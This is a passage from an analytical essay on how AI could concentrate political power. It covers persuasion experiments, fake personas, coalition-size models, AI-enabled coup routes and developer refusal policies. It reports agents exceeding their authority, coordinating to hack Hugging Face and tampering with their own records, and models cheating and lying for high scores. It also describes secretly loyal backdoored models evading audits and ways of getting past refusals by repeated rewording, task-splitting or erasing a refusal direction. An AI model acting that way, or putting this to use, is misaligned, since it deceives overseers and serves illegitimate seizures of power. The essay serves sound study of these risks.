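An accurate forecast of what will follow a policy can still mislead a minister. If governments usually cap bread prices after a bad harvest, a forecaster who learns that a cap is coming should expect shortages, because the cap is a sign of a bad harvest. The forecast could be right even if the cap had no effect. The minister needs to know what the cap would cause, and a good record at predicting elections doesn't show that a system can be used to work that out.

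Tournaments don't test the problem that worried Dubarle most, that people react to how predictions are used. Legislators don't change their votes on data centres because a bot in a competition has guessed how they will vote. If a government used the same bot to decide whom to bribe or threaten, legislators would soon behave differently, and the bot's record would describe how they used to act. Dubarle's second obstacle is smaller than it was in 1948 but remains.

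### How far a chatbot can shift opinion

A ruler who can change people's minds has less need to predict them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest test of AI persuasion so far. It involved nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The researchers measured the effect by comparing final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive chat.

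The average version of the AI moved people's views by 9.4 points. The best combination of model, instructions and training moved them by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Factual claims seemed to account for most of the persuasion. Models that the researchers told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But in the most persuasive combinations, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

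Giving the model personal details about the participant, such as age, party and earlier opinions, added only 0.43 points to its persuasive effect on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one in the United States. These experiments suggest that knowing what type each voter is gives a campaign very little extra power over them, at least in a conversation, although Simulmatics and its successors sold the idea that it would.

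People's views of candidates can be harder to move than their views of policies. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the shift at around 2 to 3 points out of 100, which is more than political advertising usually achieves. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and the pro-Trump model moved Harris voters by 1.51. The website also reports shifts of about ten points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard so much about both candidates.

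A three-point shift changes votes only among people who were close to the middle, so it does not mean that three voters in a hundred switch sides. If every opponent of a candidate moves from 20 to 23 on the scale, all of them still vote against her.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living, which none of the experiments above did. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were chatting with a human or a machine. The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The champions chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

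| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. The coaching didn't clearly help. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

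The AI's advantage seems to lie in volume, much as a punched-card sorter's did. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. An honest persuader therefore gains little by checking her facts.

The researchers also tested behaviour by inviting people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The money was real, but the amount was small, and the result does not show that the same method would get people to vote differently or join a march.

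### Fading effects, scarce attention and rival chatbots

The effects wear off. In the 2025 *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, and in the American election experiment about a third remained. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their later participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations. This fading may not matter to a campaign that needs support only on election day, but a government that wants lasting loyalty would have to keep talking to people, and it is not yet known whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect.

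People also have to pay attention in the first place. The participants were paid to chat, and Nature Asia (2025) points out that those in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Most voters would not spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a party's chatbot. If $r$ is the share of voters a campaign reaches and $e$ is the effect on each of them, the average voter moves by

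$$r \times e$$

The number of people a message reaches can easily matter more than how well it persuades them. A campaign that reaches 1% of voters and moves them by 12.9 points shifts the average by only 0.13 points, while an assistant that half the country already uses could shift it by 1 point by moving its users by just 2 points.

Another objection is that rivals will have the same tools. If two parties' chatbots reach the same voters and argue equally well, their effects should roughly cancel out. There is decent evidence that no group can keep this technology to itself. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues took an open model small enough to run on a laptop and had it draft at least 12 replies at every turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the reply most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, as much as one version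 of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o.

Distrust may also limit how well chatbots persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested ChatGPT's attempts to correct misconceptions about economics and found that they were less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. A chatbot known to speak for the ruling party might therefore persuade few people who dislike the party. But labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive in tests, so a ruler would mainly need to hide who controls the chatbot.

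### Fake people and the appearance of agreement

A small group can hide its influence by inventing people to speak for it. In 2025 researchers including Daniel Schroeder and Jonas Kunst warned of "swarms" of AI personas that keep stable identities, join communities and co-ordinate to fake a consensus. Earlier influence operations needed a person behind every few accounts, whereas AI agents could run thousands and adapt to the replies.

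The documented cases are cruder. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States, and who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes a case on what it calls China's "Cyber Special Operations". According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on covert campaigns against opponents at home and abroad. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister. OpenAI called the wider effort "resource-intensive", so it evidently still took a lot of human work. These cases document attempts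 and don't show that the personas changed many minds.

They may not have to. In the game of the ten citizens, each person resists only if she thinks her neighbours are at least about 54% likely to resist. Suppose she judges this from an online forum with 200 real members, of whom 120 openly favour resisting. That is 60%, so she resists. If the state adds 25 fake members who praise the plan, the share falls to

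$$\frac{120}{200 + 25} \approx 53\%$$

and she complies. The fake members have not changed her opinion of the plan, only her estimate of other people. This is close to what Dubarle meant when he wrote of organising a way to paralyse the other players' awareness.

She might recognise the fake accounts. But once people know that fakes are common, they may stop trusting the forum. That also helps the state, because she then has no good way of learning that 120 of her neighbours agree with her. Meeting them in person would be a better defence than spotting the fakes.

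### Who holds the messages and the channels

Opponents of a government can often get a good language model, but they can't as easily get what they need to use it. This is clearest when the task is reading people's messages. An activist group could afford US\$2,000 for a day's scanning, but it doesn't have 10 million people's messages, whereas the phone company, the owner of the messaging app and the police do.

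Forecasting is more open, because much of the information is public. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters, so a lead based on clever software won't last long, but one based on private data could. The British company Mantic already gives its system paywalled information, and according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, it has worked for a large American company and for the British government. A finance ministry with everyone's tax returns could gain a much larger lead than a company with a few subscriptions, at least on economic questions.

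Controlling what people see matters more for persuasion than having information about each person. Since March 2022, Chinese regulations have required the algorithms that recommend posts and videos to promote "positive energy", which in practice usually means praise for party policy. Ryan and colleagues describe how platforms also rank sensitive posts lower without deleting them. This lets a government decide what hundreds of millions of people see without winning an argument with any of them. Its opponents may have an equally persuasive chatbot, but few people will come across it.

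In a democracy, the company that runs a popular assistant may be in the strongest position. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that such a company could influence an election by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to them. Two candidates might pay the same price for the same service, but the model might argue fluently for one and only weakly for the other. The losing candidate would find this hard to prove, because she would see only the output she received.

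## How few people a ruler with AI would need, 2008 to 2026

A company that runs a popular chatbot might sway an election, but the winner still needs soldiers to guard the ministries, clerks to pay the soldiers, and taxpayers to supply the money. Dean Ball (2026), in *These Parchment Barriers*, argues that political power has always depended on such co-operation, and cites the philosopher David Hume's remark that rulers have nothing but opinion to support them. (Ball works at OpenAI but writes here for himself. He is not the journalist of the same surname who imagined AI personas in protest groups.) Ball thinks autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres may soon let a state manage without most of these people.

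No ruler has got that far. The systems in Xinjiang and Moscow flagged people, but officers still had to go and arrest them.

### What loyalty costs

In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues model how many people a ruler has to keep happy. The model uses the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, of size $S$, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, such as the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition, of size $W$, is the people whose support the ruler needs to stay in power.

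A ruler always has rivals. In Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a talk on the model, the speakers explain that he has to pay his coalition just enough that its members would gain nothing by defecting to one. Defecting is risky because the rival will need only $W$ supporters once he is in office and can choose them from all $S$, so a defector's chance of still being on his payroll is about $W/S$. The smaller that ratio, the bigger the bribe needed to win her over.

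Suppose a country has a selectorate of 2,000 senior officers and officials, and its ruler has US\$1 billion a year to spend. He needs 1,000 of these people to command the guards, read the reports and run the payroll. Then machines take over nearly all of this work, and he needs only 10.

Let $g$ be each supporter's yearly pay, and suppose she expects to serve for ten years. A rival offers her a single payment, $B$, in the first year, and may or may not keep her for the other nine. She stays loyal if

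$$10g \ge B + 9g\,\frac{W}{S}$$

The most a rival can promise is his whole first year's budget, divided among $W$ supporters. The lowest pay that beats this offer is

$$g = \frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000 / W}{10 - 9W/S}$$

| | $W$ = 1,000 | $W$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival keeps a defector | 50% | 0.5% |
| Largest bribe he can offer each supporter | US\$1 million | US\$100 million |
| Pay each supporter needs per year | US\$182,000 | US\$10 million |
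| Ruler's total bill per year | US\$182 million | US\$100 million |

Paying ten supporters instead of 1,000 cuts the ruler's bill by about 45%, even though each of the ten earns 55 times as much as a supporter did before. The rest of the population does worse. Suppose the electricity grid costs US\$20 million a year to maintain, and a working grid is worth US\$50,000 a year to each supporter. Giving 1,000 supporters that much in cash would cost US\$50 million, so the ruler maintains the grid, and everyone else gets electricity too. Giving it to ten supporters would cost only US\$500,000, so he buys them generators and lets the grid fail.

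This depends on the ruler being able to replace the ten. If only 12 people know how to run the machines, he can choose only from those 12, and a defector has a 10 in 12 chance of keeping her job under a rival. The bill then comes to US\$400 million, more than twice what he used to pay a thousand people. A ruler who automates his state and comes to depend on a dozen engineers may have made himself weaker.

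The model is a simplification that leaves out supporters who would quit in disgust whatever the salary. Political scientists also dispute whether the data show an effect of coalition size separate from that of democracy in general.

### Soldiers who wait to see who is winning

An army can also abandon a ruler who pays it well. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that a coup resembles a co-ordination problem more than a battle or an election. Most officers want to avoid fighting their comrades and to be on the winning side, so each tries to do what he expects the others to do. Plotters therefore rush to the radio station to announce that they have already won, because the coup will succeed if enough officers believe them.

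In February 1981 Spanish officers stormed the parliament in Madrid. That night the king appeared on television in uniform and told the army he opposed the coup, which collapsed within a day.

Army commanders deciding whether to resist a coup face the same problem as the ten citizens deciding whether to resist a plan. Suppose an army has 100 battalions and five join a coup. The other 95 could easily crush it, but each of their commanders will act against it only if he expects at least 20 others to act too. If the plotters can convince these commanders that nobody else is acting, they win with 5% of the army.

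A battalion of autonomous weapons would have no commander waiting to see what the other battalions did, so plotters who controlled it could count on it from the start. They could also use it to persuade the human battalions that resistance was hopeless. Because the plotters would still need to win over those battalions, much would depend on how many human units were left.

### From lasting tyranny to AI-enabled coups

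In his 2008 book chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan asked what would allow a totalitarian regime to last for centuries. None had so far. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China changed course after their most ruthless leaders died and their successors lost faith in the system. Caplan thought technology could prevent such endings. Better surveillance would expose doubters before they rose to the top, and a ruler who lived much longer would delay succession. A world government would also have no foreign enemies to defeat it, and its subjects would have no freer country to compare with their own. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

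Caplan was mostly concerned with technologies that would make a ruler's helpers and subjects easier to watch or more docile. In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar asked what would happen if a ruler no longer needed the helpers. They considered AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like weapons design, hacking and political strategy, which they acknowledged was far beyond the systems of April 2025. They described three ways such AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country.

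A president or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, since there would be pressure to build systems that follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask for weapons that take his orders. In one scenario, a military that fears a rival country hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has settled which takes priority when the two conflict, and in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders.

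Better drafting might not solve this. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, and a robot outside the parliament building may have no way to tell who is right. Human soldiers have the same difficulty, but some will refuse anyway, and enough refusals can stop a coup. Forethought calls this reluctance a crucial check on power throughout history.

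A different route is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve one person or group. The most likely culprit is the head of a leading AI company. He replaces his engineers with AI systems that openly obey him. He then orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Years later, the army buys weapons that run on the company's AI. The weapons pass every safety test and follow the chain of command until he orders them to disobey it.

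Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until some signal appears, but these deceptions are simple and easy to discover. Putting one into a well-known system would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice, though Forethought argues that automation would remove those colleagues.

The plan would also have to survive a series of inspections. If an auditor has a 30% chance of finding the secret loyalty in each generation, and the audits are independent, the chance that it survives five generations is

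$$0.7^5 \approx 17\%$$

This is a reason for some optimism, but the audits may not be independent. An auditor who uses the same inadequate method every time will keep missing the same thing, so the chance stays close to 70%. If the company has by far the best AI, the auditor may have to borrow it for the audit.

The remaining route is exclusive access to powerful systems. Forethought expects that fewer companies will be able to afford the most advanced AI, or that a government will merge them into one project for security reasons. Access could shrink inside a company too. Engineers currently need the best models for their work, but once the models do that work, only a few executives might still have full access to them. By 2030 a company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of its AI. Whoever commanded them could design weapons in secret, or break into the army's machines,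 which might share a flaw if the same AI had designed most of them.

The routes can also reinforce each other. In one scenario, the head of a merged American project replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, has it build secret loyalties into everything the project supplies, and eventually uses the army's robots to surround the White House.

These invented stories can't show how likely a coup is, but they do show who could no longer help prevent one at each step. Soldiers could no longer stop it by refusing to march, engineers would not be there to notice the tampering, and auditors would lack the means to find it. Other parts of the argument don't depend on robots. Governments often have legal powers they seldom use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them against selected opponents. Robodebt had already shown that a government could pursue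 many more people once it stopped assigning an officer to each case.

### A loss of power that nobody plans

Each of these routes needs somebody who wants to take over. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how people could lose control of their societies without anyone trying to seize it. They argued that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they can't run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and recruits.

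Suppose one insurance company replaces its staff with AI because a competitor has done so. Other firms follow, until wages shrink and most tax revenue comes from a few owners of data centres. The government then has less reason to pay for schools, because it no longer depends on what the pupils will earn. Voters may object, but they have less money to campaign with and can't threaten to strike. No single step is a seizure of power, and any firm or country that refuses to take part may fall behind.

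Wiener's first danger requires a person or group that uses the machines to control everyone else. Here there may be no such person or group, and so no one whose arrest would end the danger. The usual evidence that a state will neglect its people if it doesn't need their taxes comes from countries that live on oil. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, so neglect is not inevitable, at least where people have secured their rights before the money arrives.

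Hadshar described something in between in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. She imagined a country where elections go on as usual and the candidate who offers the nicest benefits wins. People are getting richer and don't mind, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and what to invest in, and shapes what everyone reads. A group like this wouldn't need to storm a parliament, so there would be no particular day on which the army had to choose a side.

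### Automated research and the checks on power

By September 2026, prominent people in the industry were giving similar warnings. Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that the head of OpenAI, who is one of the few people whose power the argument is about, named too much concentration of power and losing control of AI as two risks that could derail it.

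In the same month, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) described in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* how one company or state might suddenly leave the others behind. The group includes senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which do the research faster, until years of progress take months or less. Anthropic reported that its systems already completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

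Whether this loop accelerates or fizzles out depends on a quantity called the returns to research effort, $r$. Roughly speaking, it is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total amount of research doubles. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If $r$ is 1.5, doubling the research multiplies that workforce by

$$2^{1.5} \approx 2.8$$

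The next doubling needs twice as much research, but with 2.8 times the workforce it takes less time. If $r$ is 0.5, the workforce grows to only 1.4 times its size and progress slows.

Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. If $r$ stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times faster within about 18 months. Chan and colleagues say that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent the acceleration altogether.

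They argue that checks between states, between companies and between branches of government work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which could tempt its rivals to attack first. People with secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, automating the state would let someone seize power with the co-operation of fewer people. In the selectorate model, this means a smaller $W$.

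Davidson co-wrote the paper, so it does not independently confirm *AI-Enabled Coups*, but the list of names shows that the worry had spread well beyond Forethought. The paper also gives reasons for doubt. AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it becomes superhuman in general, and new weapons would still need factories and scarce materials. If the technology spreads quickly, the existing checks may survive.

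### One author's 23%

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (26 November 2026), a writer who signs as nonplus estimated the likelihood of the main routes and put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, arrives this century. It also assumes that engineers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

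So the 23% is not a forecast of what will happen. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that alignment is solved if it comes, should multiply:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.23 \approx 7\%$$

That leaves out worlds where alignment fails, in which a few people might still hold power for a while.

The estimate is especially relevant to Wiener because of its assumption about alignment. A perfectly aligned superintelligence would be helpless in the sense used here, because it would be enormously strong but have no aims except its users'. Another essay from the same forum, *Extreme power concentration*, argues that solving alignment could leave people living under states more stable and totalitarian than any before, because rulers could gradually replace the people they depend on.

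Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8%.

These numbers are largely one person's judgement. According to nonplus, they mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Models of this kind can be very sensitive to their inputs. If a route needs four things to happen and each has a 50% chance, the route has a 6% chance. Raising each guess to 60% doubles the result to 13%, though few people could say which guess was better.

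*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of the risk of human extinction don't come from a validated method and carry no authority by themselves. The same is true of the percentages here. The ranking of the routes is more useful because people can check the reason for it, which is that a company's own government stands in its way.

### Governments, rivals and slow offices

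A government can see a company becoming too powerful, and it has police, courts and an army to stop it. The company's supplies are also easy to trace. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips in early 2026, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. People who fear exclusive access worry that so few firms could shut everyone else out, but the small number also means that regulators know which firms to approach.

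Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how this defence might fail. The leading companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of progress at today's pace. The police and the army might then depend on the leading company's AI to protect them from attacks, including attacks by the same AI. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a small lead would turn into a huge one, though this depends on how fast progress becomes and on the government doing nothing in the meantime.

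Even a government that does act against a company may only change where the danger comes from. A president who can shut a company down can also ask it for favours, and its owner may prefer granting them to being shut down. Together they might need very few other people to seize power. This is probably the best reason to rate a partnership as more likely than a coup by the company alone.

Another objection is that a ruler's opponents will have AI too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts that AI has become a crucial tool of repression, but argues that it also helps activists organise and makes it much harder for autocrats to hide corruption. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, expects that citizens could use AI agents to check a politician's claims against the evidence and his past statements.

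These uses could matter a lot in a country where politicians need votes, but they would matter less to a ruler who needs only ten supporters. Exposing a ruler's corruption hurts him by driving supporters away, and these ten already know how he pays them.

Forethought agrees that a small group would find it hard to take over if everyone had the same capabilities. The disagreement is about whether companies will keep selling their best systems to everyone. Power is fairly widely spread for now. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

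Automating a state would also take time. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs to actually doing half of them in under three years, and a 50% chance that this will take under ten. After personal computers became invaluable for most jobs, they took about 20 years to be adopted in them. Governments are rarely the quickest to change. In ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State*, Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, calls much of what governments do slow and ineffective, and discusses how they should respond if everyone else adopts AI agents first.

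During those years, a ruler would still depend on people who could see what he was building. But he might not have to automate the whole state before seizing power. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks, so he could automate only the units most likely to refuse his orders. Governing afterwards would be harder, because he would still need people to run the ports, hospitals and power stations, and they could strike. Slow automation is therefore a better defence against a lasting dictatorship than against the coup that begins it.

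### Whether the machines obey well enough

All of these routes assume that the machines obey their owner. In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authority in several incidents. In the most notable one, described by Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests co-ordinated, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own records.

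People disagree about how to read such behaviour, much as Wiener and Samuel disagreed about a checkers program. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two authors say they have no special expertise in AI, argues that there is little evidence the agents acted of their own volition. It adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, is more worried. He argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

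Either account should discourage a ruler, because replacing officials with machines would not necessarily give him honest reports. If he scores his AI agents on how few protests occur in each district, they may stop reporting protests. Village officials in China, who at least had to fear punishment, left births out of their reports for a similar reason.

Still, a ruler only needs AI servants that are better than his human ones. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 30% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, and each decides independently. About 300 will refuse, and the other 700 will see them do it. A thousand copies of one AI model, given the same order in the same situation, will probably all do the same thing. If the model also has a 30% chance of refusing, the ruler gets complete obedience 70% of the time.

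The ruler can also test an order in private on a copy of the AI first, which he can't do with a regiment because the soldiers would talk. The test may mislead him if the model behaves differently in real use, and he could lose his whole guard at once to a flaw that every copy shares. Forethought notes that someone could carry out a successful coup with systems that only appear loyal, and rule until those systems take power from him.

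So today's agents look too unreliable for a dictator to depend on. That may change, because nearly every customer wants agents that follow instructions more reliably, and companies have a commercial reason to supply them. An agent that never exceeds its orders would be safer for a hospital or a bank, but it would also suit a ruler well, unless its makers had trained it to refuse some of his orders.

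## Who may make the machine refuse, 2024 to 2026

A soldier can refuse to fire and a clerk can deliberately lose a file, but a helpless machine does what its user tells it. If machines take over the work of soldiers and clerks, the only refusals left will be those someone arranged in advance. Legislators can ban a use, and a developer can forbid a task by contract or train its model to decline it. Courts can intervene afterwards if they learn what happened.

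When a model refuses to help rig an election, it is following a decision that people at a company made months earlier. Training it to refuse doesn't give it aims of its own. The check on power has moved from soldiers, who could refuse orders, to the developer. This may make refusal more reliable, since it no longer requires courage in the moment, but it also lets one company make a decision that a thousand soldiers would once have made separately.

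### What European law forbids

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its list of banned practices has applied since 2 February 2025. Several of the bans cover things that governments and employers have tried. Nobody may score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated part of life. Police may not use a system that uses only a person's profile to predict whether they will commit a crime. Companies may not build face-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. Employers may not use AI to read employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The bans would stop the warehouse owner from scanning faces in the canteen for resentment, but not from searching messages for the word "union".

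Police may not use live face recognition in public places except to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to search for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must allow the use, and a judge or an independent authority must approve it. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

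Under these rules the Moscow police could not have stopped metro passengers merely for attending a rally. But they could still have searched recorded footage for a protester's face, because the Act regulates identification after the event but does not ban it. A government could also accuse protest organisers of terrorism, which is on the list of serious crimes, and a judge would then decide whether to allow live identification.

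The Act has two larger gaps. It does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also covers only programs that infer something from data, not those that only carry out rules people have written. The Act would probably not cover Robodebt's averaging formula or many of the rules on the Xinjiang police app. Wiener's second danger does not require AI, so a law about AI does little to address it.

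Enforcement began slowly. National authorities have been able to impose fines for banned practices since August 2025, but many governments missed that month's deadline for naming the authorities. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. This is a weakness because the police are the most likely to break the ban on live face recognition.

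### What American law allows

The United States has no comparable federal list. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, and in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police usually need one to get records of a person's past movements from a phone company. American agencies have taken the view that the ruling does not apply to data that anyone can buy. So a detective who would need a warrant to get a woman's location from her phone company may be able to buy it from a broker who got it from her weather app.

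In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act to close this gap, but the Senate did not vote on it. A language model could now assemble such purchased data into a file on every adult in the country, perhaps without any official breaking a law, so a promise to use AI only for lawful purposes does not rule this out.

### Refusals that developers write

In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a document it uses in training, called Claude's constitution. Most of it describes values for Claude to weigh against each other, but it also contains a few absolute prohibitions. One forbids Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its armed forces or its economy. In less flagrant cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power openly and by a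 fair process, and whether elections, courts or the press can still hold them to account.

Anthropic reasons much as Forethought does about coups. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that a seizure of power needs, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. But it wants Claude to refuse openly, without lying to the people responsible for it or sabotaging their work.

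OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, focuses on particular harms. In it, OpenAI commits not to let its models be used for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode people's participation in civic life. That would cover most of the steps in a takeover, though the wording would fit less well if a few officers carried out a coup without surveillance or persecution.

Both companies can rewrite these documents whenever they like. Anthropic also says that its constitution covers its general models and that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. This limit matters because a defence ministry is the sort of customer that asks for a specialised model.

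To train a refusal, developers collect requests that the model should decline and similar ones that it should accept. The model writes several answers to each, people or another model grade them against the written rules, and training then makes the better answers more likely. In Wiener's terms this produces a preference and not a constraint. Suppose a model refuses a forbidden request 99% of the time, and a user tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent chance of success. The chance that at least one gets through is

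$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A patient user can also split the job up. A model that would refuse to plan the arrest of every judge might help one person compile a list of addresses, another schedule vans, and a third draft a press release about court reform. Human accomplices can be fooled this way too, but they may talk to each other and work out the plan.

Training a model to refuse more often can also make it turn away people with legitimate questions, since most people who ask about coups are students or novelists. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

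Refusals also don't stop anyone who has a copy of the model. In 2024, researchers led by Andy Arditi studied 13 openly available chat models and found that refusal depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. After they erased it, the models mostly stopped refusing and kept nearly all their other abilities. A government that runs such a model on its own computers could do the same. A developer's written rules therefore restrain a ruler only if the models he can alter are much worse than the ones he has to rent.

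### Agents that obey the law

Some lawyers would prefer that the law determine what AI agents refuse to do. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build agents to obey a broad set of laws, and that governments not use agents built without this requirement. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and will break the law for them. The risk of prison gives a human official a reason to refuse an illegal order, but an agent faces no such risk, so they want the law to place duties directly on agents without giving them rights.

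This approach is attractive because elected legislators, rather than companies, would decide what the machine refuses. It might have helped with Robodebt, which officials launched despite their own lawyers' warnings. An agent that refused to issue the debt demands until somebody resolved the legal question would have been harder to ignore than a memo.

The proposal would not protect people from oppressive laws. China's birth quotas were official policy, and a law-abiding agent would have enforced them. Nor would it protect people from abuses that legislators have not prohibited. An American agent built on this principle would refuse to tap a phone without a warrant, but it might well compile a file on every adult from purchased data. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over this difference between unlawful uses and lawful ones that a company considers too dangerous.

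### Two limits in a contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the version made for national security customers had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Officials could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The contract terms always ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person deciding that it should.

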